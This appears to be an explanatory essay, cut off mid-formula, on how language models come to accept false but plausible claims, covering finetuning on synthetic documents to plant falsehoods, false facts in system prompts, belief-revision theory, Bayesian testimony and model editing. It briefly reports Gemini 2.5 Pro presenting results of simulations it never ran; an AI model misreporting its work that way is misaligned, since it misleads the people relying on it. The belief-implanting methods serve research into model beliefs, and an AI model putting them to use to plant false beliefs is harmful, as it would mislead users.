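# How language models come to believe false but plausible information

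## How does a language model take in information?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a passage will continue. Nearly everything it can report about the world comes from text. Most of that text is the enormous collection of documents its developer trains it on, and a user or a search tool supplies the rest when the model answers. Both sources contain falsehoods, and models repeat some and reject others. Researchers are using a growing number of experiments to study which ones models repeat and why.

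Bakers usually bake cakes at 350°F. A language model could encounter the false claim that they should use 450°F (about 230°C) across thousands of recipes and articles during training, or just once, on a web page that a search tool fetches during a conversation. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested something similar with the cake claim and 23 other falsehoods on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In one version, they put the false claim in the instructions that precede a conversation. In the other, they trained the model further on 40,000 machine-written documents that treated the claim as true. Both versions mostly used the false claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, unless the claim was absurd. But when a second model argued against the claim over four turns, the trained models usually continued to support it, while the prompted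 ones often stopped doing so.

The comparison is imperfect, since 40,000 documents are far more material than one set of instructions. But it raises the question of what, besides the claim itself, determines whether a model comes to believe it.

### Prediction, pretraining and finetuning

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then gives a probability for every token that might come next. For the prompt "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

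The numbers that fix these probabilities are the model's weights. They start out random, and pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, gives them most of their content. The developer feeds in the opening of a passage, compares the prediction with the token that really comes next, and shifts the weights slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. For a passage with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and weights $w$, the procedure pushes down the loss

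$$L(w) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_w(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Every symbol in this formula refers to text or to the model, so no term raises the loss because a passage is false. Suppose nine in ten cake recipes in the collection give 350°F, the tenth gives 450°F, and nothing in the surrounding words tells the two kinds apart. The loss is then lowest when the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to 350°F and 0.1 to 450°F, even if 450°F makes the better cake.

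A model trained to predict text may still track the truth. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that we cannot infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. Likewise, a model that somehow represents where New Orleans is will predict many passages about the city better than one that does not. This argument seems right, but it shows only that training a model to predict text can lead it to track the truth, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

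Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining should produce errors even when the training text contains no false sentences. They divide plausible strings of text into valid ones and errors, and show that generating only valid strings is at least as hard as telling the two apart. Up to correction terms, the rate at which a model generates errors is at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify strings. Telling valid strings from errors is feasible when the facts follow a pattern, but birthdays follow none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, and its wrong answers will be plausible dates.

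Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts. It also changes the weights, so its effects last. Developers use it to turn a predictor of web pages into an assistant that answers questions. They commonly have people rate the model's answers, then train the model to make the highly rated kind more probable. Raters may know the right answer, so this training can favor true answers, but only through the raters' approval. Tests with answer keys reward correctness more directly. Kalai and colleagues point out that most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", so a confident guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Researchers also finetune models to plant particular claims in them, as in the cake example.

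### Context and retrieval

A model's context is the text it receives when it answers. It includes the user's question, the conversation so far, any standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt) and any documents that other software has added. In retrieval, software fetches such documents, often from the web, before the model answers. The model therefore receives a retrieved page in the same context as the user's own words.

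Nothing in the context changes the model's weights. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes how a model with fixed weights recomputes the influence of its context on every pass, whereas finetuning makes the information part of the weights. The context's influence ends with the conversation. Assistants that appear to remember their users from one week to the next may have software that saves notes and pastes them back into the context. A falsehood in the weights can surface for any user until the developer trains the model again, while a falsehood on a web page affects only conversations in which retrieval adds that page to the context.

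One might expect the lasting route to be the stronger one in every respect. It is not. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, removed the problem of unequal amounts by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either in context or as finetuning data. One set described invented celebrities, always with the name first: Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film. The test ran the other way, from the film to the name. With the documents in context the model was almost always right. After plain finetuning its accuracy was near zero, because it kept preferring names that had stood in the answer position during training. (Finetuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge, and much better when the researchers added inferences that a model had drawn from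 the documents in context.)

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that shows the same weakness. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, recalled 83% of a set of facts when they were in its prompt. After twenty training passes over 30 such facts, it recalled 100% when questions used the original wording, but only 50% when they were rephrased. The cake experiment had better results, probably because its documents were so varied. When Slocum and colleagues increased the variety of the documents without changing their number, the model applied the planted claims much more widely.

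A model can also point to its context as the source of a claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. When the unmodified model went along with one, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Versions of the model that had learned a false fact in training were far more likely to present it as their own knowledge.

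### What it means for a model to believe something

Most of the researchers who run these experiments define belief behaviourally, so a model believes a claim to the extent that it consistently answers, reasons and acts as if the claim were true. Sutradhar and Roger adopt this usage, and *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) similarly measures belief by what a model states and which actions it chooses. Consistency matters because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, models readily take a description of a situation as an invitation to play a role. One compliant answer about cakes is therefore weak evidence of belief. The evidence would be stronger if the model also set the temperature to 450°F in code for an oven, allowed for hotter ovens when estimating a bakery's repair bills, and kept to the figure when someone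 disputed it.

Whether any of this deserves the name of belief is a matter of dispute among philosophers. The behavioural sense descends from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. On a rival view, a believer needs some internal structure that reflects the proposition it believes, such as a sentence in an inner language of thought. Herrmann and Levinstein do not insist that belief requires this in general, but they doubt that anyone will find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. Its behaviour consists almost entirely of text, and nobody can pay it to bet honestly. Its internal numbers, on the other hand, are open to inspection. They therefore look for an internal representation of truth and propose four standards for it, each of which a model can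 meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- accuracy: it is mostly right on matters where the model ought to know the answer;
- coherence: it respects logic and does not change when someone rephrases the sentence;
- uniformity: it takes the same form for cities as for numbers;
- use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein had reason to ask for more than accuracy from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Two other researchers had trained one to separate true statements from false ones, and it scored above 80% on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had evidently picked up something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences.

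The predictive side of the dispute can also be tested. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases, in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They then tested whether a single number, a degree of belief inferred from some of the answers, could predict the others. For the most capable models, it ranked the answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The predictions were much poorer for weaker models such as Gemma 3 4B. Most experiments on false beliefs use small or medium open models, so "belief" is a looser description of the systems that researchers have studied most. Still, the weaker models' answers did vary systematically with the inferred number,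 so the description roughly applies to them.

Smolin and Wilder also asked whether a belief belongs to the weights alone or to the weights together with a particular context. They had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 reason about the same case several times and state a probability each time. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which reasoning came before. A model can therefore have a fairly stable leaning in its weights but a different belief in a given conversation, and a retrieved document may change that belief without changing the leaning.

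### Plausibility and accuracy

A claim is accurate if it matches the facts, and plausible to a given model if it fits what that model already believes. Accurate claims are often plausible, but a claim can also be only one of these, or neither.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | Bakers usually bake cakes at about 350°F. | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
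| **Implausible** | The Assad government in Syria fell in December 2024 (for a model whose training data end before then). | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance. |

The concrete and gravity claims are among the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues planted. Roman concrete has a reputation for repairing itself, and only the methane is wrong, so the sentence conflicts with little that a model has learned. The cube law contradicts the physics textbooks in the training data.

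How plausible a true claim seems to a language model depends on the model's training data. To a model with older data, a report that the Syrian government has fallen looks like a mistake or a hoax, because that government had survived more than a decade of civil war. To a model with newer data, the same report looks unremarkable. Slocum and colleagues chose real events of this kind because they were newsworthy, and wrote false versions in which the events had not happened. Newsworthy events tend to be surprising, so the false versions seemed more plausible. The Llama model often favored the false versions even before anyone had trained it on them.

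One can measure a claim's plausibility without knowing whether it is true. Before training the model on false claims, Slocum and colleagues gave it a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. They also asked it to rate each claim from 1 to 10, but these ratings were worse at predicting how well training would implant the claim.

What a model has already learned affects both how much it resists a new claim and what else it learns from that claim. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, finetuned eleven open models on arbitrary pairings from an invented novel, in which the emblem of Paris was a crab and that of Tokyo a zebra. The animals secretly stood for continents, and the test was whether a model would also give Munich a crab. Across 70 such hidden relations, success correlated closely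 with how easily a probe could read the underlying relation from the model before finetuning (0.87 to 0.92 within each model). The model's ability to recall the underlying facts predicted success less well. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, report a starker case involving values rather than facts. Two models with identical finetuning adopted different values because they had earlier trained on different documents.

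Wording also affects how much weight a model gives to the same evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told nine open models about 64 tosses of a coin, either as a full list of outcomes or as a count of heads and tails. Both forms carry the same evidence about the coin, and either should have as much weight as 64 new tosses. Depending on the model, the list had as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, and the count had as much as 9 to 151.

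The same wording can also have different effects depending on whether a model is finetuned on it or reads it in context. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers finetuned Qwen3-32B on documents stating that "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". Afterwards, the model acted as if X were true only when the system prompt called it Qwen3. When such statements were in the context instead, the model acted as if Qwen3 believed X, but did not itself act as if X were true.

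These findings suggest that the same text can teach a model different things, depending on the model's prior (the probability it assigned to the claim beforehand), how the text frames the claim, and whether the text appears in training or in the context. If learning depended mainly on a claim's accuracy, models would learn the news from Syria as easily as the baking temperature, and the methane in the Roman concrete would be as hard to teach them as the cube law of gravity. This conclusion could be wrong, or true only of small models.

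## How should a reasoner revise its beliefs when told something new?

A reasoner can believe something false without having reasoned badly. A careful person who finds the same wrong baking temperature in three good cookbooks ought to believe it. To judge how a language model handles a claim, we need an account of what it should have done, given what it already believed and how good the evidence was. Philosophers and mathematicians have developed two main accounts. One treats beliefs as sentences that a reasoner either holds or doesn't, and the other treats belief as a matter of degree. Both describe ideal reasoners, and neither was developed with language models in mind.

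### Adding and removing beliefs

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out the all-or-nothing account, now called AGM after their initials, in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences, $K$, that contains everything that follows logically from it. No person or model has beliefs like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives a more realistic reading, due to the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which $K$ contains what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have noticed.

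A set of beliefs can change in three ways. Expansion adds a sentence and its consequences, and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent. If a cook with no opinion about how hot to bake cakes reads that they bake at 350°F, adding that belief is expansion. If the cook then learns that the recipe was a joke, the right response is contraction, which means returning to no opinion about the temperature rather than concluding that 350°F is wrong. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) studies this kind of case in language models by withdrawing evidence that had supported a belief in the context.

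Revising by a sentence $p$ combines the other two operations. The reasoner first contracts by the negation of $p$, then expands by $p$:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p.$$

The hard part is contraction, which means choosing what to give up. Suppose a cook believes that water boils at 100°C at sea level, that the kitchen is at sea level, and that the kitchen thermometer is accurate. The thermometer then shows 94°C in a pot of boiling water. At least one of the three beliefs has to go, and logic alone does not determine which. Dropping all three would restore consistency but waste information, and AGM's guiding idea is to give up as little as possible. The reasoner considers each largest subset of the old beliefs that avoids the conflict, selects the best of these subsets, and keeps the beliefs that all the selected ones share. Gärdenfors later proposed ranking beliefs by their entrenchment,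 roughly how much they explain and how useful they are in inquiry. On that ranking, the cook should doubt the thermometer or the altitude before the boiling point of water at sea level.

Every AGM revision satisfies six basic postulates:

- Success: the reasoner believes the new sentence afterwards.
- Consistency: the new set of beliefs contains no contradiction, unless the new sentence contradicts itself.
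- Inclusion: the reasoner comes to believe nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the new sentence jointly imply.
- Vacuity: if the new sentence conflicts with nothing, the reasoner drops nothing.
- Closure: the new set contains all its own logical consequences.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision.

*Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) stresses that these postulates describe rational revision, so we should expect real reasoners to break them. Language models do, as when Gemini 1.5 Flash broke Closure: after finetuning taught it that Daphne Barrington was the director of a film, it could not name the film's director.

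The six postulates do not ensure that a reasoner gives up as few beliefs as possible. A reasoner could satisfy all of them by discarding its old beliefs whenever a new sentence contradicted them, and keeping only that sentence and what follows from it. Later theorists have therefore added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new sentence.

AGM's Recovery postulate for contraction goes further. It requires a reasoner who gives up a belief and later takes it back to regain everything lost along with it. This works for someone who briefly thinks they have lost a dollar, but it can also work badly. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing she had any children. If a reliable source then says that Cleopatra did have a child, Recovery restores the beliefs in both a son and a daughter, even though those beliefs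 came from the novel.

### Refusing a claim

Fermé's *Revising the AGM Postulates* describes Recovery and Success as the most criticized postulates. Critics object to Success because it requires the reasoner to accept every input. An AGM reasoner told that gravity weakens with the cube of distance must accept the claim and revise its other beliefs about physics to fit. A defender could reply that the theory applies only after the reasoner has decided that the input is credible. That reply is coherent, but it leaves the theory silent on how to judge credibility, which is the decision that matters most for a model processing text from the open web.

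*A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision* (Hansson, 1999) describes theories that give new information no automatic priority over old beliefs. In semi-revision, the reasoner accepts a new claim only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. In Makinson's screened revision, the reasoner rejects any claim that conflicts with a protected set of core beliefs. Selective revision lets the reasoner accept part of a claim. For example, a reasoner told that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane could accept that the concrete repairs itself without accepting that methane is involved.

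These theories make fit with existing beliefs an official part of the standard, and this has a cost. If a core belief is false, screened revision protects it from every correction. In the Syrian example, a model with older training data could reject the true report. (Strictly, theorists distinguish revision from updating, which applies when the world itself has changed. A model that updates can accept the news from Syria and still hold that its old belief used to be true.)

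These theories also don't directly address whether beliefs are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that belief revision theory concerns the consistency of beliefs rather than their truth. A reasoner with thoroughly false beliefs can satisfy every AGM postulate as long as those beliefs are consistent with one another.

### Bayes' rule

An AGM reasoner either believes a sentence or does not, so the theory cannot express, as probabilities can, that a report has made a claim somewhat more likely. The usual argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability is based on betting. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a simple case in which a reasoner assigns 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative. The reasoner should then be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that together return 1, so it loses 0.10 whatever happens.

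Bayes' rule determines how such a reasoner should respond to evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}.$$

The last fraction is the prior odds. The one before it is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log odds.

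Suppose a report has a likelihood ratio of 20. A claim with a prior of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. The report raises them to 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. The same report has very different effects on other priors:

| Prior probability | Prior log-odds | Probability after the report | Log-odds after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 95% | 3.0 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 17% | −1.6 |
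| 0.001% | −11.5 | 0.02% | −8.5 |

The report adds 3.0 to the log-odds in every row, so a reasoner that ends at 0.02% has responded to the evidence as much as one that ends at 95%. If a model still rejects a claim after reading a document that supports it, we cannot conclude that the model ignored the document without knowing the probability it gave the claim beforehand.

Relying on plausibility is therefore partly rational. When two claims have equally good evidence, a reasoner should be more confident in the one that better fits its earlier beliefs, and it should require far more evidence for the cube law of gravity than for methane in Roman concrete. But its confidence is only as reliable as the prior and the likelihood ratio behind it, and either can be wrong.

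A reasoner that follows Bayes' rule perfectly can still reach a wrong conclusion if its prior is wrong. A model that gave the fall of the Syrian government a 1% chance, and then read one report with a likelihood ratio of 20, should raise its estimate only to 17%. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise it to 80%. Unless the prior is extreme, a little good evidence is enough to overcome it, but no amount of evidence can move a prior of exactly zero. The rule also makes the reasoner certain of the evidence itself, with no way to undo that certainty. AGM contraction does let a reasoner give up a belief it has accepted, which is one reason to consider both accounts.

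Misjudging the evidence can do more lasting damage, because the error recurs with each new document. The 40,000 documents that taught Llama 3.3 70B that cakes should be baked at 450°F were not independent, since researchers had them all written to take the same claim for granted. A reasoner that knew this should have given them hardly any weight. If it instead treated them as independent, and each had a likelihood ratio of just 1.001, together they would add 40 to the log-odds, enough to make a claim with a prior of 0.001% almost certain.

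### How far should testimony move a reasoner?

Much of what a model reads is testimony, in which somebody states that something is so. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used two examples to work out how much weight testimony deserves. In the first, a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten watches someone draw one of 1,000 numbered tickets from an urn and announces number 79. The prior probability of that number was one in a thousand, but after the announcement it is 90%. In the second, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness announces that a white ball was drawn. The prior is again one in a thousand, but the probability that the announcement is true is only 9 in 1,008, or less than 1%.

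The two cases differ in how many false reports are possible. A witness lying about the ticket has 999 false numbers to choose from and would seldom pick 79, while a witness lying about a black ball can only say that it was white. The likelihood ratio is therefore almost 9,000 for the ticket and only 9 for the ball.

Multiple-choice questions, which researchers often use to test models, fall between these cases. Suppose a question has four options, and a source names the correct one with probability $r$. When it is wrong, it picks one of the three wrong options at random. If answer A is correct, the source names it with probability $r$. If A is incorrect, the source names it only by making a mistake, which has probability $1-r$, and then landing on A out of three wrong options. The likelihood ratio when the source names A is therefore

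$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At $r$ = 25% the ratio is 1, so the reasoner should not change its beliefs, because the source does no better than guessing. Below 25%, the source's choice of an answer is evidence against that answer. At $r$ = 70% the ratio is 7. If the reasoner had given A a probability of 20%, the odds go from 1 to 4 up to 7 to 4, and the probability rises to about 64%. The other three options share the remaining 36% in the same proportions as before. The reasoner's final confidence in the source's answer should equal the source's reliability only when all four options started out equally likely. Researchers can compare these figures with how much a model actually changes its probabilities when it gets a hint from a source of stated reliability.

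The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. Laplace warned in *On the Probability of Testimonies* that this assumption fails when some wrong tickets resemble the right one, or when the witness has a motive for naming a particular ticket. In the first urn, if a lying witness would pick number 79 one time in nine, perhaps because of a bet on it, the probability that 79 really came out drops from 90% to 7.5%.

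If everyone who gets a question wrong makes the same mistake, a wrong source always names the same answer. When a source that is right 70% of the time names that answer, the likelihood ratio is only 7/3, and a prior of 20% rises to 37% instead of 64%. Mistakes tend to cluster on plausible wrong answers, so a reasoner should give testimony for them less weight than the simple formula suggests.

The weight of agreement between sources also depends on how their errors arise. If two independent sources that are each right 70% of the time both name A, its odds are multiplied by 49 and its probability rises from the prior of 20% to 92%. If the second source merely copied the first, the probability should stay at 64%, where the first source left it. Laplace made the same point about witnesses who could hear one another. Many web pages copy others, so counting pages is a poor way to measure evidence.

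A reasoner may also penalise an unlikely claim twice, by lowering its estimate of $r$ because of the claim and then applying the formula to that same claim. The prior in the formula already accounts for how unlikely the claim is. Hearing an unlikely claim is still a fair reason to trust the source less next time.

### What would a correct revision of a model be?

Unlike an urn in a probability problem, a language model doesn't come with known contents. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve problems that arise when we try to apply theories of belief revision to a model. In model editing, researchers change a model's weights to replace one of its answers. They typically specify the change with just a prompt and a new completion, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London".

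Several of the problems concern which other beliefs should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, should it conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or something else? If it learns that the moon is made of cheese, should it also conclude that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock? Even modest facts have consequences that are hard to quantify. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should affect how likely we think it is to be venomous, but experts may disagree about how much, and the average of their estimates may not match what any of them believes.

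How a model should respond to new information also depends on what it already believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many unobserved objects the reasoner thinks the world contains, so two reasoners can rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple. We should therefore check a model's background beliefs before calling its response irrational, but Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had done so.

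Of the twelve problems, missing context seems the most serious, at least for a study of false beliefs. An edit comes with no source or evidence, so there is no likelihood ratio to put into Bayes' rule. It also gives no indication of whether the model should defer to the person making the edit or resist. Developers want a model to accept their corrections and reject falsehoods from strangers, but a bare prompt and completion could be either. Most tests of editing replace true answers with false ones. Earlier work had found this easier than correcting a model's mistakes, so success on these tests is weak evidence of how well the methods would repair errors.

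Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has a definite set of beliefs to revise. A model trained on text by many authors may simulate their various beliefs, and if so, it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. The model's confidence is also ambiguous, because it can express 80% confidence either by giving an answer a probability of 80% or by writing, with near certainty, that it is 80% sure. An edit might change one and not the other. Finally, it is not obvious why a few steps of training on one sentence should cause anything like belief revision, since pretraining on a fixed collection of text never required the model to revise its beliefs about a changing world.

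To get a case with a definite right answer, the researchers built a small world of their own. They generated text containing 100,000 facts about people and things, and made some facts depend on others, so that where someone studied affected their likely occupation. On this text they trained a language model with 83 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. They also fitted an exact Bayesian reasoner to the same text. It counts how often each fact appears, and works out a person's likely occupation by averaging over the places where they might have studied:

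$$P(\text{job} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{job} \mid \text{school}) \, P(\text{school} \mid \text{person}).$$

The Bayesian reasoner added each requested edit to its counts as new evidence with a stated weight, such as 1,000 further observations. The language model was briefly finetuned on the edit instead. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University, which in this world should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but did not infer the change in occupation.

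This was typical. When an edit should have changed a connected fact about the same subject, the model answered the edited question correctly 100% of the time, up from 90%. Its accuracy on the connected fact fell from 97% to 1%, because the right answer had changed and the model almost never gave the new one. On these connected facts, the average gap between its probabilities and the Bayesian reasoner's grew from 0.34 to 0.59. The model's beliefs about other subjects hardly changed, so the edits were precise, but they did not carry over to the connected facts that should have changed. In the Coates example, the model still did not agree that the sentence it had just learned "is true".

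These numbers come from one editing method and a model that, as its makers acknowledge, lacked some basic logical abilities. Larger models can do better. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, used its false baking temperature in code for an oven. Still, the experiment establishes that a model can reliably give a new answer without revising its beliefs in anything like the Bayesian sense. Repeated edits may do further harm. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that they disturb how a model weighs outside documents on facts that nobody edited.

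Models come much closer to the Bayesian standard when the evidence is in their context. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared expected and observed changes of belief in five families of models, and found that larger and more capable models followed the theorem more closely. Filbry and colleagues tested models on an invented science, in which they had to identify a protein from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gave the prior probability of each of eight classes of protein and the information needed to calculate how likely each result was. When they had to answer at once, all five open models eventually put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right class than an exact Bayesian reasoner did. When the three newest could write out their reasoning first, they came close to the exact probabilities, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B,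 matched the Bayesian reasoner's success throughout.

A harder version required numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this requirement but reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could execute code, it ran the simulations and produced probabilities close to the correct ones.

Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models for the probabilities of related future events, each in a separate conversation. For almost every combination of model and law of probability, the answers broke the law in more than half of the scenarios. When Gemini gave its answers within a single conversation, its rate of violations fell to 10%. A model can evidently calculate well with beliefs in its context and still lack a stable set of its own. Unlike the protein prompts, an ordinary web page doesn't supply a prior or a way to judge each result, so the model has to estimate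 both from what it learned in training.

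## Does training on text favour what is true?

A model judges a new claim by what it learned in training, and its training text contained contradictory claims on almost every subject. Although pretraining does not reward truth as such, models usually answer ordinary factual questions correctly. One possible reason is that people repeat true claims more often than false ones. Another is that mistakes vary too much for any one wrong answer to become common. Models may also learn to recognise accurate writers. Despite all this, a model could still come to believe a falsehood that is popular, consistent and well presented.

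### Popular falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) provides the best-known evidence that pretraining can teach falsehoods. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The paper calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if the training text makes it likely. The best model tested, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave only the answer that you smash a mirror, while the largest gave the answer that you will have seven years of bad luck.

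Lin and colleagues had expected this, because a larger model fits its training text more closely, including the superstitions in it. But they had written more than half of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it reliably got right, so the 58% is not an estimate of how often GPT-3 repeated falsehoods in general.

The trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on a version with two options per question. Scores now seem to rise with size even among base models, which have only been pretrained. Base models still do much worse than chat models of similar general ability, so a good part of the improvement probably comes from later training that rewards truthful answers.

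Some of these scores also overstate what models know. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could reach 79.6% on the older multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-option version was meant to fix this, but in *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) could still tell its true answers from its false ones 68.9% of the time using only six surface features, such as length and the number of negations. Guessing would give 50%. Negations helped most, since the truthful reply to a question about a myth is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues have released a subset of 476 questions on which the six features barely help.

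More pretraining does not steadily move a model from favouring what sounds true to favouring what is true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested publicly released snapshots of OLMo 3, an open model, from throughout its pretraining. They showed each snapshot obvious claims labelled true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then asked about surprising ones, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. The labels on the obvious claims fitted both what is true and what sounds true, and the snapshots switched back and forth between the two rules when judging the surprising claims.

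The switches could be very sudden. In a related test, the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3, so the model could either calculate the next answer or just continue the sequence. The version with 32 billion weights went from 81% correct to 0% and back to 82% within about 40 billion tokens of training, while its results on ordinary tests stayed steady. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general ways of solving a problem compete for limited room in the weights, and that the latest training data determine which one the model uses.

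### How often a claim appears

The simplest explanation for a model's correct answers is that its training text repeated the facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. Models with up to 176 billion weights answered a question correctly more often when more of these documents existed, and the relationship was causal.

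Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put the effects of repetition and model size into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from subjects with millions of publications to some with fewer than 50, and checked the references against library databases. They scored each reference for accuracy and fitted

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma),$$

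where $P$ is the number of weights, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the other symbols are fitted constants. These two variables accounted for 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families. The proposed explanation is that a model stores more facts than it has room to keep apart, so the facts interfere with one another. Repetition strengthens the trace of a fact, and a larger model has less interference. When the trace is too weak, the model produces a reference that looks right and does not exist.

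Most of these questions concern undisputed facts, where the danger is that a model forgets them. On disputed matters, repetition can favour either side. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched large public pretraining collections for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, such as the supposed link between vaccines and autism. A non-negligible share of the documents supported the claims, and models sometimes repeated them. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) found that models were less likely to classify a statement as false if they rated it as common. But the models produced those ratings themselves, and may have rated a claim as common because it seemed believable.

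### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

Repetition cannot explain which answer a model favours when the right and wrong ones appear equally often. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied this case by training small models from scratch on mathematics. The main collection had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, and the two differed only in their mathematics.

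Some of the wrong solutions contained a random error. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but an error in the last step might give 2x + 11. Others belonged to a collection in which the same false rule was applied to every problem of the same type. For example, multiplying only the first term in the bracket turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, which makes the final answer 2x + 5.

Researchers usually test a model's preference for correct answers by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer. This overstates the preference when errors vary. Suppose a model has learned that half the solutions to a problem in its training text are right, but cannot predict which of ten possible errors a wrong solution will contain. It gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer is then ten times as likely as any one wrong answer and wins every comparison,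 even though the model has only reproduced the mix in its training text.

Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with every wrong one that the error-generating program could have written:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N},$$

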